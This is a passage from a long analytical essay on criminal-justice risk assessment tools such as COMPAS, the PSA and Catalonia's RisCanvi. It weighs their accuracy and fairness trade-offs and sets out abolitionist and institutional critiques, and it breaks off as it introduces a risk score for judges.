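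Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. If cases reach them more or less at random, the two sets of defendants should be about equally risky. Researchers know the outcomes of the 90 defendants the lenient judge released, and can have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of them to jail. That leaves 80 people free, as under the strict judge, and the researchers can compare how many in each group of 80 missed court. They don't have to guess what a jailed person would have done, because the algorithm only adds to the lenient judge's detentions.

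The algorithm did better than the stricter judges in this kind of comparison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that stricter judges jail additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, instead of starting with the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release.

To simulate a complete policy, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to consider releasing people whom judges had jailed, whose missing outcomes they estimated from similar defendants who had been released. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or reduce the jailing rate by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while also narrowing racial disparities. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* applies the second figure to a city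 where about 50,000 people spend time in jail each year, and finds that about 20,000 fewer would do so. Most of those spared jail would be Black or Hispanic, since these groups account for nearly 90 percent of jail stays.

The gains come from changing which defendants are jailed. Suppose judges release one defendant with a 60 percent chance of missing court and jail four with a 15 percent chance each. Jailing the one and releasing the four leaves the expected number of missed court dates unchanged, with three fewer people in jail. The net reduction doesn't show that the policy also jails some people who now go free.

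Another result suggests that judges err in large part because they are inconsistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a model trained only to imitate judges' decisions, without data on what people did after release, would have reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a model follows the judges' general policy but leaves out the random variation in their decisions.

### What the simulation cannot show

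The 41.9 percent figure assumes the algorithm replaces every human decision, but judges may depart from a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports preliminary results from a field experiment in which giving a judge the PSA had little overall effect on decisions.

It also depends on outcomes that never happened. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling them in rests on unverifiable assumptions. Comparing lenient and strict judges is convincing for defendants on whom judges disagree, but it cannot show how people whom every judge would jail would behave if released. Some defendants have no released counterparts. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible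 for release.

These gaps can lead an algorithm to reverse judges' prejudices instead of reproducing them. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) considers a decision-maker who is harsher to one group and so lets only its safest-looking members into the data. Those members do better than their recorded traits would suggest, and an algorithm trained on them favours the group. In the paper's baseline model, the reversal grows with the decision-maker's bias. The result concerns only who gets into the data. If police record the same conduct more often for one group, the outcomes themselves are skewed, and the reversal need not occur.

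A simulation also cannot show what judges were trying to do. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) distinguishes a prediction mistake from a preference, such as leniency toward young defendants or those with unusual family circumstances. A judge who knowingly releases a risky 19-year-old appears to have predicted badly if only missed hearings are counted. Kleinberg and colleagues tested several other aims, including reducing violent crime and racial disparity, and still found gains, but they could not test every aim a judge might have.

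The biggest gap, though, is political, because the algorithm doesn't determine how a city will use it. The same algorithm can cut crime by a quarter, cut jailing by two-fifths, or do some of both. A county that feared headlines about a released defendant could use a better ranking to choose more carefully whom to jail, without jailing fewer people.

### The cost of fairness

If better predictions are worth having, it matters how much a court gives up when it adjusts them to treat groups more equally. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) tried to measure this loss in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. Like Long, they derive a single risk cutoff from the harms on each side of the decision. If jailing one person does a fraction c of the harm of a violent crime, the best policy is to jail everyone whose chance of committing one is above c, whatever their race.

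Equalizing detention rates or false positive rates generally requires a different risk cutoff for each race. Compared with a single cutoff for everyone, this jails some defendants who score below it and releases some who score above it. To estimate the effect, Corbett-Davies and colleagues took 3,377 defendants from the Broward County data, built their own model to predict arrests for violent crime within two years, and compared policies that each jailed 30 percent of defendants.

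| Requirement | Jailed people who fall below the single cutoff | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

They also reported that the single cutoff would jail 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those not arrested for a violent crime, it would jail 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. The calculation assumes that jail harms every defendant equally, and it leaves out long-term effects, including any crime that jail might cause.

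Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reject the premise that a less accurate model makes the public less safe. Courts care about future violence, but the data record arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests well will overestimate how dangerous Black defendants are. A fairness constraint that lowers the model's accuracy in predicting arrests could therefore improve its accuracy in predicting crime, or at least reduce it by less than the arrest figures suggest.

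They also claim that models enlarge the bias in their data. They found that Black defendants in ProPublica's records were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high COMPAS score. When they trained a standard logistic regression on the same records, the ratio in its predictions rose to 2.66. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the regression seems to have been trained to predict the COMPAS label itself. The result shows that a copy of COMPAS can exaggerate the original's pattern, but COMPAS's designers did not train it on its own scores.

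The main test compared a standard model with one adjusted to flag both groups equally often. The standard model wrongly flagged 90 people, and the adjusted model only 3. But the number of people who reoffended without being flagged rose from 231 to 421, with most of the increase among Black defendants. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai question whether that increase is a real drawback, because the records count arrests rather than crimes. The article's terms for the two kinds of error swap meaning partway through, so the figures here follow its explanation of the results.

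Corbett-Davies and colleagues held the number of people jailed constant, but in this comparison the adjusted model correctly flagged 190 fewer people and wrongly flagged 87 fewer, a total of 277. Much of the change may therefore come from general leniency, which a court could get by raising the cutoff for everyone. The test can't separate that from the effect of equal treatment.

The objection to arrest data is stronger than the one based on the experiment. If arrests overstate Black defendants' risk, the percentages in the table are too high, and the Broward data can't show by how much. Corbett-Davies and colleagues partly addressed this by predicting only arrests for violent crime, though Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that those are biased too.

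A compromise is to stop insisting on exact equality. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose choosing the model that minimises

Σ Wᵢ (α FNRᵢ + β FPRᵢ)

where Wᵢ is group i's share of the population, and α and β are the harms that officials attach to a missed reoffender and a wrongly flagged person. The false negative rates of any two groups may differ by no more than a small tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. More models can meet this condition, so designers have a better chance of finding an accurate one. It also forces officials to write down α and β, which otherwise stay buried in the choice of cutoff.

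### Validation, audits and the courts

Officials can enforce such choices only if somebody tests the tool. The second argument for improvement is that a risk score, somewhat like a medical device, needs proof that it works before use and regular checks afterwards.

Published scores and later arrests are not enough to show whether a tool was deliberately designed to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant while appearing neutral. In both racial groups, 20 percent of people reoffend, and the official jails anyone with a risk score above 30 percent. For Black defendants, he uses prior arrests to sort people into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent. For white defendants, he ignores prior arrests and gives everyone a score of 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for both groups, yet everyone he jails is Black.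 To distinguish this from a lack of information, an auditor would need to know which facts the designers had and which they left out.

In the United States, trade secrecy often prevents this. Loomis faced this problem in Wisconsin, where the state's Supreme Court required disclosure of the tool's weaknesses but not its formula. A presentence report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that the company keeps its method secret and that scores describe groups of offenders. It must also say that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it rates minority defendants too high. The score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The court reasoned that Loomis could still check the facts about himself that went into the score. He could therefore correct a wrong conviction date, but not challenge the weight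 the formula gave it. The required warnings give judges a reason to be cautious but no estimate of how far off a score might be.

Later litigation has allowed slightly more access. Nguyen and colleagues describe *Flores v. Stanford*, a 2021 federal case in which an expert witness could examine COMPAS, but only under strict confidentiality terms. They also cite the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who argues that courts should not carry trade-secret privilege over from civil cases to criminal ones. Courts could instead order narrow disclosure to the defence and forbid it to share the information.

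Nguyen and colleagues look for a constitutional basis for the fairness tests that computer scientists use. They connect due process with the choice of facts that may go into a score, and equal protection with both equal results for groups and similar treatment of similar individuals. Computer scientists formalise similar treatment by requiring that the difference between two people's results never exceed the difference between their relevant circumstances.

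The Supreme Court has given some support to both group and individual fairness. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), it held that a law's disproportionate effect on one race is relevant but does not by itself make the law unconstitutional. In other cases, it has read equal protection as requiring the government to treat "similarly situated" people alike. Several states list the facts that a risk tool may use, and California has rules on group fairness, but Nguyen and colleagues found few rules that protect similar people from getting different scores.

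One proposal builds on judicial scrutiny, under which American courts demand a stronger justification for some distinctions, such as those by race, than for others. Auditors would rank fairness criteria and demographic groups by how much scrutiny each deserves, and check the most important first. This would give audits a basis that judges recognise, but defendants would still have no right to equal error rates, because under *Washington v. Davis* a gap like the one in Broward would not be enough to strike down a tool.

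Europe relies more on regulators. The AI Act requires periodic evaluation of high-risk systems, and Catalonia has already commissioned an outside audit of its risk assessment tool, RisCanvi. Singh and Castillo report that the audit found a high false negative rate and large differences in false positive rates between Spanish nationals and foreigners. The auditors recommended replacing the tool's formula with CatBoost, a more complex method that combines many decision trees.

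### When equally good models disagree

Singh and Castillo tested whether a simpler model could replace RisCanvi. They worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal definition of recidivism into a computer program, which let them label 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, about 17 times as much data as RisCanvi's current training set. They then built points-based models in which progress in rehabilitation could lower a prisoner's score but never raise it, and searched for versions whose error rates differed little by age, sex and nationality.

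With a tolerance of 1 percentage point in the error on past cases, the search produced 78 models that were about equally good. Their weights were often quite different, and any of them would have been a plausible choice. When applied to 1,881 people released in 2019, all 78 produced the same result for nearly 70 percent of them. Two models picked at random produced the same result for a given person 91 percent of the time. Most of the differing results were for people close to the cutoff.

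The models disagreed less than they could have, since models with the same error rate can in theory make their mistakes on entirely different people. Earlier studies found more disagreement in other datasets, including the COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have reduced the range of models that qualified, and they caution that the result comes from a single prison system.

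Still, for roughly 560 of the 1,881 people, at least one acceptable model would have changed the risk label. Many of these models would meet a standard that sets a minimum accuracy and a maximum gap between groups, so the standard would not settle which label those people get. Singh and Castillo propose to resolve doubt in the prisoner's favour by using the lowest score from any of the models. A person is then labelled high risk only if all 78 models produce that rating. The rule works like an automatic appeal, which matters because a prisoner has no practical way to discover that another valid model would have rated him lower.

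The table compares this rule with the current tool and CatBoost. Balanced accuracy averages the share of recidivists and the share of non-recidivists that a model classifies correctly.

| Results for people released in 2019 | RisCanvi | CatBoost | Lowest of 78 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 63.6% | 71.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 46.6% | 27.8% |
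| False negative rate | 84.3% | 12.1% | 31.1% |
| Largest gap in false positive rates, in points | 7.5 | 11.4 | 0.5 |
| Largest gap in false negative rates, in points | 15.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |

RisCanvi's accuracy looks respectable only because 71 percent of these people did not return to prison. The lowest-score rule is much better at distinguishing those who return from those who don't, and its errors fall more evenly across groups. This supports Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's argument that designers who look for a less discriminatory model of similar accuracy can often find one. The comparison also uses returns to prison instead of arrests, which avoids part of the dispute over arrest data.

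But by the same figures, the improved tool would wrongly flag about 370 of the roughly 1,340 people who stayed out of prison, compared with about 70 under RisCanvi. Most of RisCanvi's errors are ratings that were too low given what people later did. A more accurate and more equal replacement could therefore make parole harder to get for several hundred people who would not have returned to prison, unless the justice department also raised the cutoff or changed the consequences of a high rating.

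Standards for models also have limited effect on how officials use the scores. Singh and Castillo cite reports of cases in which prison staff lowered a high RisCanvi rating after review and gave their reasons, but prosecutors then quoted the original score in parole proceedings to oppose the prisoner's release.

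## The critique that fair scores leave the harms of punishment in place

Every measure described so far applies to a score or a label, not to what officials do to a person because of the label. Critics of the tools start from that omission.

### One tool in two counties

Suppose two counties, Alder and Birch, use the same tool to flag people who are likely to miss court. Each county has 500 Black and 500 white defendants. In each group, 100 people would miss court if a judge released them without help. The tool flags 150 people in each group, 60 of whom would miss court. It therefore passes every test of equal treatment that can be computed from the flag, including demographic parity. In Alder, a clerk texts each flagged person before the hearing, while in Birch, a judge jails each flagged person for 30 days.

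| | Alder County | Birch County |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value, both groups | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate, both groups | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| False negative rate, both groups | 40% | 40% |
| Response to a flag | text message | 30 days in jail |
| Total for all flagged people | 300 messages | 9,000 days in jail |
| Part that falls on people who would have come to court anyway | 180 messages | 5,400 days in jail |

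Officials could swap the two policies without changing any of the percentages. A more accurate tool would still leave Birch very different from Alder. A perfect tool would flag exactly the 200 people in each county who would miss court, and those in Birch would spend a total of 6,000 days in jail. None of them would be jailed because of a wrong prediction, but someone who thinks 30 days is a wildly excessive response to a missed hearing would object to all 6,000 days.

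Error rates still matter in Birch, because a gap in false positive rates there would mean that one group spends more time in jail. Chouldechova calculated that, under the same 30-day policy, Black defendants in Broward would get 6.4 extra days. If defendants were sent a text message instead of being jailed, the same gap would mean about one extra message for every five people. The metrics describe how a county divides a burden between groups, and the county's policy determines how heavy that burden is.

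The response can also distort the metrics. If Alder's messages got half of the 120 likely absentees to court, only 60 of the 300 flagged people would miss it, and the measured PPV would fall from 40 to 20 percent. An auditor might conclude that the tool had got worse. If nobody retrained it, the tool would keep scoring people as though the messages didn't exist. *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020) notes that critics call such overestimates "zombie predictions".

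The risk cutoffs that Long and Corbett-Davies and colleagues derive account for the harm of jail, but they allow only two responses, jail or release, which excludes Alder's text message.

An agency can also make its response harsher by changing only the tool's recommendation. According to Green, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement altered its risk tool in 2017 so that it would recommend detention in every case. In *Fairness Deconstructed*, Movva (2021) argues that fair predictions do not show that a bail hearing was fair, because the risk score is only a proxy for the hearing's result, which is release, money bail or detention. Movva adds that people judge fairness partly by how officials reach a decision, which comparing predictions with outcomes cannot capture.

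### Barabas's argument in *Beyond Bias*

In *Beyond Bias* (2020), a law review essay, Chelsea Barabas, then at the MIT Media Lab, makes a broader argument about what fairness research leaves out. She examines two approaches to making risk assessment tools fair. One develops formal fairness criteria, such as calibration and error rate parity, and studies the trade-offs between them. The other sets "managerialist" standards, which require minimum levels of accuracy, transparency and validity. Examples include audits and the warnings that Wisconsin attaches to COMPAS scores.

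Barabas objects that both approaches define bias too narrowly. An engineer who closes a gap in error rates spreads the tool's mistakes more evenly, and a state that demands a validation study checks that the tool predicts what its maker claims. Neither asks whether the court should use the prediction the way it does. Barabas writes of the fairness of "the outcomes that these tools produce" in the journal's abstract, but of the fairness of the tools in the version she posted online. The journal's wording is better, because Birch County's tool treats both groups alike and the county's defendants still spend 9,000 days in jail.

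In Catalan prisons, for example, both approaches Barabas describes would favour replacing RisCanvi with the lowest-score rule, although the rule would wrongly label more people as high risk. Whether that is acceptable depends on how a high rating affects a prisoner's chance of parole.

Barabas wants researchers to ask whether predictive tools reflect and reinforce the punitive practices that lead to unequal outcomes. Sam Doyle's file suggests how a tool could do both. Most of his points for a new arrest come from a pending charge, a conviction and a missed hearing, so the score reflects what police and judges have already done to him. If the judge jails him, and he later accepts a two-month sentence to get the case over with, that sentence will count against him the next time police arrest him. His score could rise without any change in his conduct. The argument can't establish how often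 this happens without data.

She also wants them to ask how data systems and "penal ideology" together make punitive practices seem natural. Penal ideology here roughly means the belief that confinement is the normal response to crime.

### How a record becomes a reason for jail

This claim is easier to judge in the case of missed court dates. Most court systems record every missed date as a "failure to appear". According to a paper from NAPSA, an association of American pretrial agencies, that label is dated and too broad. People often miss court by accident or because of unavoidable circumstances, not because they are trying to escape.

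The PSA gives Doyle two points for his missed hearing whether he had left the state or his bus had broken down. The legal scholar Lauryn Gouldin argues in *Defining Flight Risk* that people who flee and people who fail to turn up pose different kinds of risk, not different degrees of the same risk. She thinks pretrial tools should distinguish between them, which they don't, because cheaper and less intrusive measures can deal with much of the problem. The label "failure to appear" makes a missed hearing sound like the defendant's fault, and officials are used to responding to fault with jail. If the file said "no transport" instead, an official might consider a bus pass.

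The prediction can still be accurate. Someone who missed a hearing because he had no car may well miss the next one for the same reason, so a tool can reasonably use the first absence to predict another. The critique concerns the inference from "likely to miss court" to "should be in jail". A score supports only the first statement, but a judge who sees a 5 out of 6 may feel that it supports both.

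*Datafication of Law*, a study of federal sentencing, extends the claim beyond bail. It argues that data on past sentences are not a neutral record, that the way officials turn judges' decisions into data tends to carry old patterns into the future, and that the data then influence new decisions.

Barabas later examined, in *Care as (Re)capture* (2023), how officials used a software product called Verus in prisons during the COVID-19 pandemic. She argues that they used it to produce accounts that portrayed criminalised communities as dangerous and shielded prisons from liability for neglect. The case is direct evidence that officials use data to defend an institution, but it bears only indirectly on bail, where a judge reads a score that somebody else designed.

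### Abolition as a starting point

Barabas concludes that researchers need an abolitionist understanding of the carceral state's function. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts offers one in *Abolition Constitutionalism* (2019), tracing the carceral state back to slavery and arguing that keeping Black people subordinate is part of its function. If she is right, a tool that helps courts and prisons run more smoothly does harm unless it also makes them smaller.

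Green, who judges the tools by abolitionist aims, gives examples of steps towards a world without prisons. These include ending capital punishment and the use of criminal records to deny people housing or the vote, spending more on education and health care, and responding to violence in other ways.

According to Barabas, this starting point changes which problems researchers try to solve, what they claim from data, and what gaps they look for in it. A researcher studying missed court dates would ask what keeps people from getting to court instead of who will be absent. The researcher would also claim less from the same records, for instance that police arrested a person again, not that the person is dangerous. The researcher would also look for facts that courts don't need to collect. ProPublica's data from Broward show when people entered and left jail, but not who lost a job or a home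 in between. Some critics have gone further and built a tool that scores judges.

Barabas had developed part of this with colleagues in *Interventions over Predictions* (2018). They argued that the main ethical question about the tools is their purpose, more than their bias or accuracy. They proposed using machine learning to help identify the causes of crime, so that officials could reduce the risk instead of only predicting it. A fact can predict well even if nobody can change it. Doyle's age, for example, adds two points to his new-arrest score. Whether he has a ride to court might predict less but be more useful to know, because someone could arrange one.

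Some abolitionists use technology themselves. In *Race After Technology*, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2019) contrasts the carceral system's software, which "codes for inequity", with Appolition, an app that raises money for bail. Its organisers hoped to enrol 600 people at a kickoff event, and after the launch in November 2017 they had 8,000. By the time Benjamin wrote, Appolition had raised $230,000, enough to post a $5,000 bail for 46 people at once. That is a small number, but the app helps get people out of jail without predicting what they will do.

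### Green on hidden discretion

Green says supporters of the tools expect scores to replace biased judgments with objective ones and thereby reduce incarceration. He argues that the tools move discretion to other people and other moments, where fewer people notice it, and he describes four places where it ends up.

Designers have chosen to define risk as the chance of a new arrest or missed hearing, typically over six months to two years, and to leave out the harm that jail does to the defendant. A jailed person has little chance to commit a crime outside, so by this definition release always looks like the riskier option. A tool that also counted the harm of jail might favour release far more often.

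Staff also use discretion when they collect the facts. Green cites a New York prisoner who was denied parole in 2016. A rehabilitation coordinator had answered "yes" to a question about whether he appeared to have notable disciplinary issues, although he had no infractions in the previous decade. Some staff choose their answers to get the score they want. In one study that Green cites, they played down risk factors for minority defendants with low-level offences and interpreted the facts harshly for people accused of sexual or violent crimes.

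Someone must then decide where "high risk" begins. In some tools, as few as 3.8 percent of people in the highest category are rearrested. By Long's formula, a court that jailed people at that level of risk would have to believe that wrongly releasing someone does about 25 times as much harm as wrongly jailing someone. Judges and other officials often don't know what probability a category stands for, so they could apply that ratio without realizing it.

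Politicians can also change the consequences of a score. In New Jersey, police rearrested several people whom judges had released on certain gun charges. The Attorney General's office then pressed the courts to make the tool recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk. The state soon extended the recommendation to more offences.

Finally, judges decide whether to follow the tool. In Cook County, Illinois, they departed from it 85 percent of the time and released far fewer people than it recommended. Judges using one tool for juveniles often overrode recommendations to release but rarely those to detain.

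Not all of this applies to every tool. The PSA uses only official records, so an interviewer has little room to skew the answers, and its public formula makes the definition of risk easy to find and dispute. Discretion can also favour defendants, since a county can raise its threshold as well as lower it. Green accepts that discretion alone is not an argument against the tools, because any reform leaves some discretion. He objects that the tools' effects depend on the politics around them, which he thinks mostly favour punishment.

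He offers a precedent from sentencing. In 1984 Congress created mandatory guidelines, partly to reduce racial disparities that came from judges' discretion. The guidelines shifted much of that discretion to prosecutors, and both incarceration and racial disparities grew. The comparison is imperfect, because those guidelines bound judges and risk scores usually don't, but it shows that officials can make a procedure more uniform and its results harsher.

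### Formal and substantive equality

Green argues that the impossibility theorems support the same critique. He distinguishes two reasons a tool might give Black defendants higher scores. One is human bias in the records, for example when heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods leads to more recorded arrests there. The other, which he calls population inequity, would remain even if the records were perfect. If discrimination in housing, schools and drug enforcement has left a group more exposed to conditions that lead to crime, an accurate tool will rate members of that group as riskier on average.

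To isolate population inequity, Green imagines a tool that has unbiased records and predicts perfectly who will reoffend. Suppose a court used it on two groups of 1,000 people each, and 50 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second would reoffend. The tool would flag 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second. It would make no mistakes, so its error rates would be equal across the groups and its scores would be calibrated. But if the court jailed everyone flagged, it would jail the first group at two and a half times the rate of the second. In Green's view, such a court would appear neutral while punishing Black people for conditions that discrimination had imposed on them.

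Green then describes the theorems as a conflict between two ideas of equality. Formal equality means treating similar people the same way, and calibration fits it because people with equal risk get equal scores. Substantive equality concerns how groups end up, given their different circumstances, and Green connects it with error rate parity, which spreads the burden of mistakes evenly. In his view, the theorems prove that formally equal decisions in an unequal society must lead to substantively unequal results.

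The conclusion is plausible, but the theorems don't prove it. Green's perfect tool has both calibration and error rate parity and still produces the inequality he objects to, so error rate parity can't be the same thing as substantive equality. Green would have a stronger argument if he relied on simpler arithmetic, since a perfect tool must flag a larger share of a group with a higher base rate. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), he accepts part of this point, noting that equal error rates don't address injustices that come from accurate predictions.

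American courts have resisted arguments based on unequal results. Warren McCleskey, a Black man whom Georgia had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, presented statistics showing that race affected who received death sentences. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld his sentence because he had not proved that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. The Court also accepted some variation between cases as a consequence of discretion. Green hopes that a standard formula will make such statistics harder to dismiss, because courts could attribute less of the disparity to discretion. His own finding that the tools leave plenty of discretion in place weakens this argument, and he concedes that statistics alone may do little to persuade a court.

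Green's 2022 paper uses college admissions to explain what governments could do instead. A university can judge everyone by the same grades, which carries forward the effects of unequal schools, or it can give some applicants special treatment, which leads to lawsuits. A government has more options because it can improve the worst schools before anyone applies and make life better for people who never get a degree.

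For bail, the equivalent of improving the schools is reducing the differences in base rates. Green suggests improving access to education, welfare and housing, citing evidence that this reduces crime, and repealing laws that criminalised behaviour in order to control minorities. If base rates became equal, a tool could satisfy both calibration and error rate parity. The equivalent of making life better without a degree is changing what happens to people with high scores. Courts could detain fewer people whatever their risk, or respond to a high score with practical help.

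The second approach is the difference between Birch and Alder. The mathematics still applies. If one group in Alder had a higher base rate, a tool with equal PPVs and true positive rates would still send that group more unnecessary text messages, but few people would call that unjust.

Green considers the usual metrics an appropriate guide when a gap between groups doesn't reflect a social hierarchy and the decision doesn't make one worse. He says less about defendants who are likely to hurt someone soon. A text message reminder is an obvious improvement on jail for a person who forgets court dates, but not for a person who has threatened to kill his former partner. Green points to support programs that have reduced reoffending, so he has an answer for some high-risk people. But a judge deciding whether to jail the person who made that threat would still want to know whether any of those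 programs works within days.

### The critique without abolition

A person can accept much of this without wanting to abolish prisons. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan co-wrote a textbook on fairness and machine learning, and he describes the work as a long exercise in disillusionment. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether it would have been just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had investigated it and found no racial disparity.

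He thinks that question would still need an answer, because comparing groups is only one way to find fault with the tool. A defendant might also object that the state denied him something it owes everyone, such as a chance to understand and challenge the decision. Others might object that jailing many people harms a neighbourhood, including residents who never go to court. Fairness researchers mostly compare groups and write much less about the other complaints.

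Some scholars object to detaining people for crimes that have not happened, which they call precrime. They argue that it fails to respect people as responsible agents who can choose to obey the law. Narayanan takes no side, but calls the debate important and separate from the one over racial disparities. Green notes that the Supreme Court first held this kind of detention constitutional in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), and that two justices thought it incompatible with fundamental human rights. He worries that reforms built on risk scores accept that ruling without reopening the argument.

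Narayanan calls it a "category error" to ask whether an algorithm is fair on its own, because fairness belongs to the whole system of decisions, which also includes officials, rules, appeals and consequences. He also describes fairness work as a bandage for a bandage, because institutions use algorithms to cover deeper problems and researchers then patch the algorithms. But he doubts that anyone can easily test whether such patches delay deeper reform.

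The phrase "category error" overstates the case in a place like Birch. Once a county has decided to jail everyone the tool flags, a racial gap in false positive rates is a racial gap in who goes to jail needlessly. Narayanan partly accepts this. He and his co-authors consider error rate parity a meaningful diagnostic that may reveal discrimination in the wider system, but they don't think designers should be required to satisfy it. Hellman similarly treats unequal errors as a warning sign. Narayanan also credits the fairness movement with some practical successes. Police in Britain, for example, changed a risk tool after critics objected that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

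Barabas calls for abolitionist thinking, while Narayanan wants a better study of institutions and would quantify more things. He points out that the New York simulation left open how a city should weigh crime against jailing. Researchers could measure how much harm detention does and set the threshold accordingly. They could also study who benefits from help. In his example, two students have the same score because they are equally likely to drop out of college. One is struggling with the work and the other plans to start a company, so tutoring would help only the first.

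He is also more cautious about politics. Since redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States, he expects fierce resistance to fairness rules that introduce it through technical definitions. He thinks supporters should try to change public opinion instead, and this advice applies to Green's larger proposals too.

Some people take a middle position and would abolish the tools but not the prisons. *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) notes that opponents of pretrial scores are sometimes called "abolitionist" simply because they want to end the use of the scores. In *Abolish! Against the Use of Risk Assessment Algorithms at Sentencing*, Schwerzmann (2021) argues on philosophical grounds for ending their use in sentencing. One of her arguments is that a score reduces a person's life to a present they can't escape, which leaves little room for the idea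 that people change. Sara Friedman of the Council of State Governments Justice Center, a policy organisation, takes a similar view in Center for Justice Innovation's *A Line in the Sand* (2025), where she says she thinks a system with the power to take away people's liberty shouldn't use AI to do so.

### Anderson's reply to Barabas

The journal that published *Beyond Bias* printed a two-page reply alongside it, *Reaction to "Beyond Bias"*, by Anderson (2020), a law student and the journal's reactions editor. Anderson restates the essay as three propositions. She is willing to grant two of them, that narrow work on bias misses deeper problems and that the important questions are about punitive practices and how data make them look natural. She rejects only the proposition that an abolitionist understanding of the carceral state provides the framework for answering those questions.

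Her main reason is that Barabas relies on theory and doesn't explain how anyone would carry out the reform. She also expects an abolitionist approach to depend on qualitative data, such as interviews and observation. She warns that samples may be small or unrepresentative, people may behave differently when watched, and researchers may see what they expect to see. She fears the result would be another unfair system based on unreliable data.

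The objection about data is the weaker of the two. Barabas calls for researchers to find and fill gaps in the data, and many of those gaps are numerical, such as how many people lose their jobs while in jail. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used large sets of court records, without interviews, to study racial discrimination by New York judges. The existing numbers also have the faults that Anderson lists. Bail data are a severely unrepresentative sample because they leave out what jailed people would have done if released, and arrest records depend on where police choose to look. Rejecting a source for these faults would therefore mean rejecting the data behind the risk tools too.

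The objection about practicality is stronger. A judge has five minutes for Doyle's hearing, and an account of what the carceral state is for won't settle whether he goes home. But some of the changes critics want are ordinary. *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* points to a wide variety of evidence-based measures that can reduce incarceration without a risk score. Alder's text messages wouldn't need a score either, since the county could send them to all 1,000 defendants. A county can adopt such measures without accepting any abolitionist claims, though, so their success would not show that the abolitionist framework is needed.

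Barabas's later work deals with practice more directly. Besides the Verus study, she has written about how researchers can turn down harmful projects. In *Refusal in Data Ethics* (2022), she argues that engineers often lack the concepts they need to question and resist the power relationships behind their work. Her doctoral thesis, *Uninventing Carceral Technology*, describes four experiments meant to help bring about a world where people no longer create harmful algorithms. Success so far seems limited, as Eiger, Hansen and colleagues (2026) report in *Technology Before, During, and After Incarceration* that new technology, including AI, is spreading throughout the American carceral system.

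Anderson disputes only the critique's abolitionist conclusion, which leaves most of the critique unanswered. Narayanan reaches much of the same diagnosis without that conclusion, so a reader who rejects abolition would still have to explain what Birch County's fair and accurate tool had done for the 300 people in the county's jail.

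## The case for turning AI on judges, prosecutors and police

Some critics of risk assessment want to use statistics and AI to examine the officials who decide whether people go free, instead of the defendants. Birch County has a risk score for each of the 300 people in its jail but doesn't score the judge who jailed them, although a different judge might have sent half of them home.

### Studying up

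In a 1972 essay, the American anthropologist Laura Nader observed that her colleagues wrote a great deal about poor and colonised people and little about colonisers, corporations or government agencies. She urged them to study the powerful as well, and called this "studying up". She thought citizens could not hold institutions to account without knowing how they worked. She also expected such research to be difficult, because powerful people can refuse to give researchers access.

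In *Studying Up*, Barabas, Doyle and colleagues (2020) argue that research on algorithmic fairness should turn its attention to people in power. Their example is pretrial risk assessment. Most fairness researchers accept the court's question of who will miss court or be arrested again, and look for a fairer way to answer it. Barabas and colleagues instead ask about the people who hold authority in the courtroom.

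*Power, Data, and Studying Up* (Chodrow, 2025) turns the idea into an exercise for college students. In one case, police send officers to neighbourhoods with high past arrest rates, and a politician calls those neighbourhoods "blighted". Someone studying up would ask how police decide where to patrol, and how many arrests they would make elsewhere if they looked as hard. A student might first ask why there is so much crime in those neighbourhoods.

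The reason for assessing officials first is partly moral. The law presumes Sam Doyle innocent, and he never volunteered for assessment, whereas a judge accepted a public office with legal duties, and the public has an interest in whether she carries them out. The reason is also statistical, because Doyle's next hearing is a single event and a prediction about whether he will attend has to rest mostly on what other people did. A busy judge makes hundreds of bail decisions, which researchers can study directly. Any change in how she sets bail also affects every later defendant in her courtroom.

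### A risk score for judges

Barabas, Doyle and two colleagues built a risk assessment tool to show what this could look like. They describe each step in *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process*.

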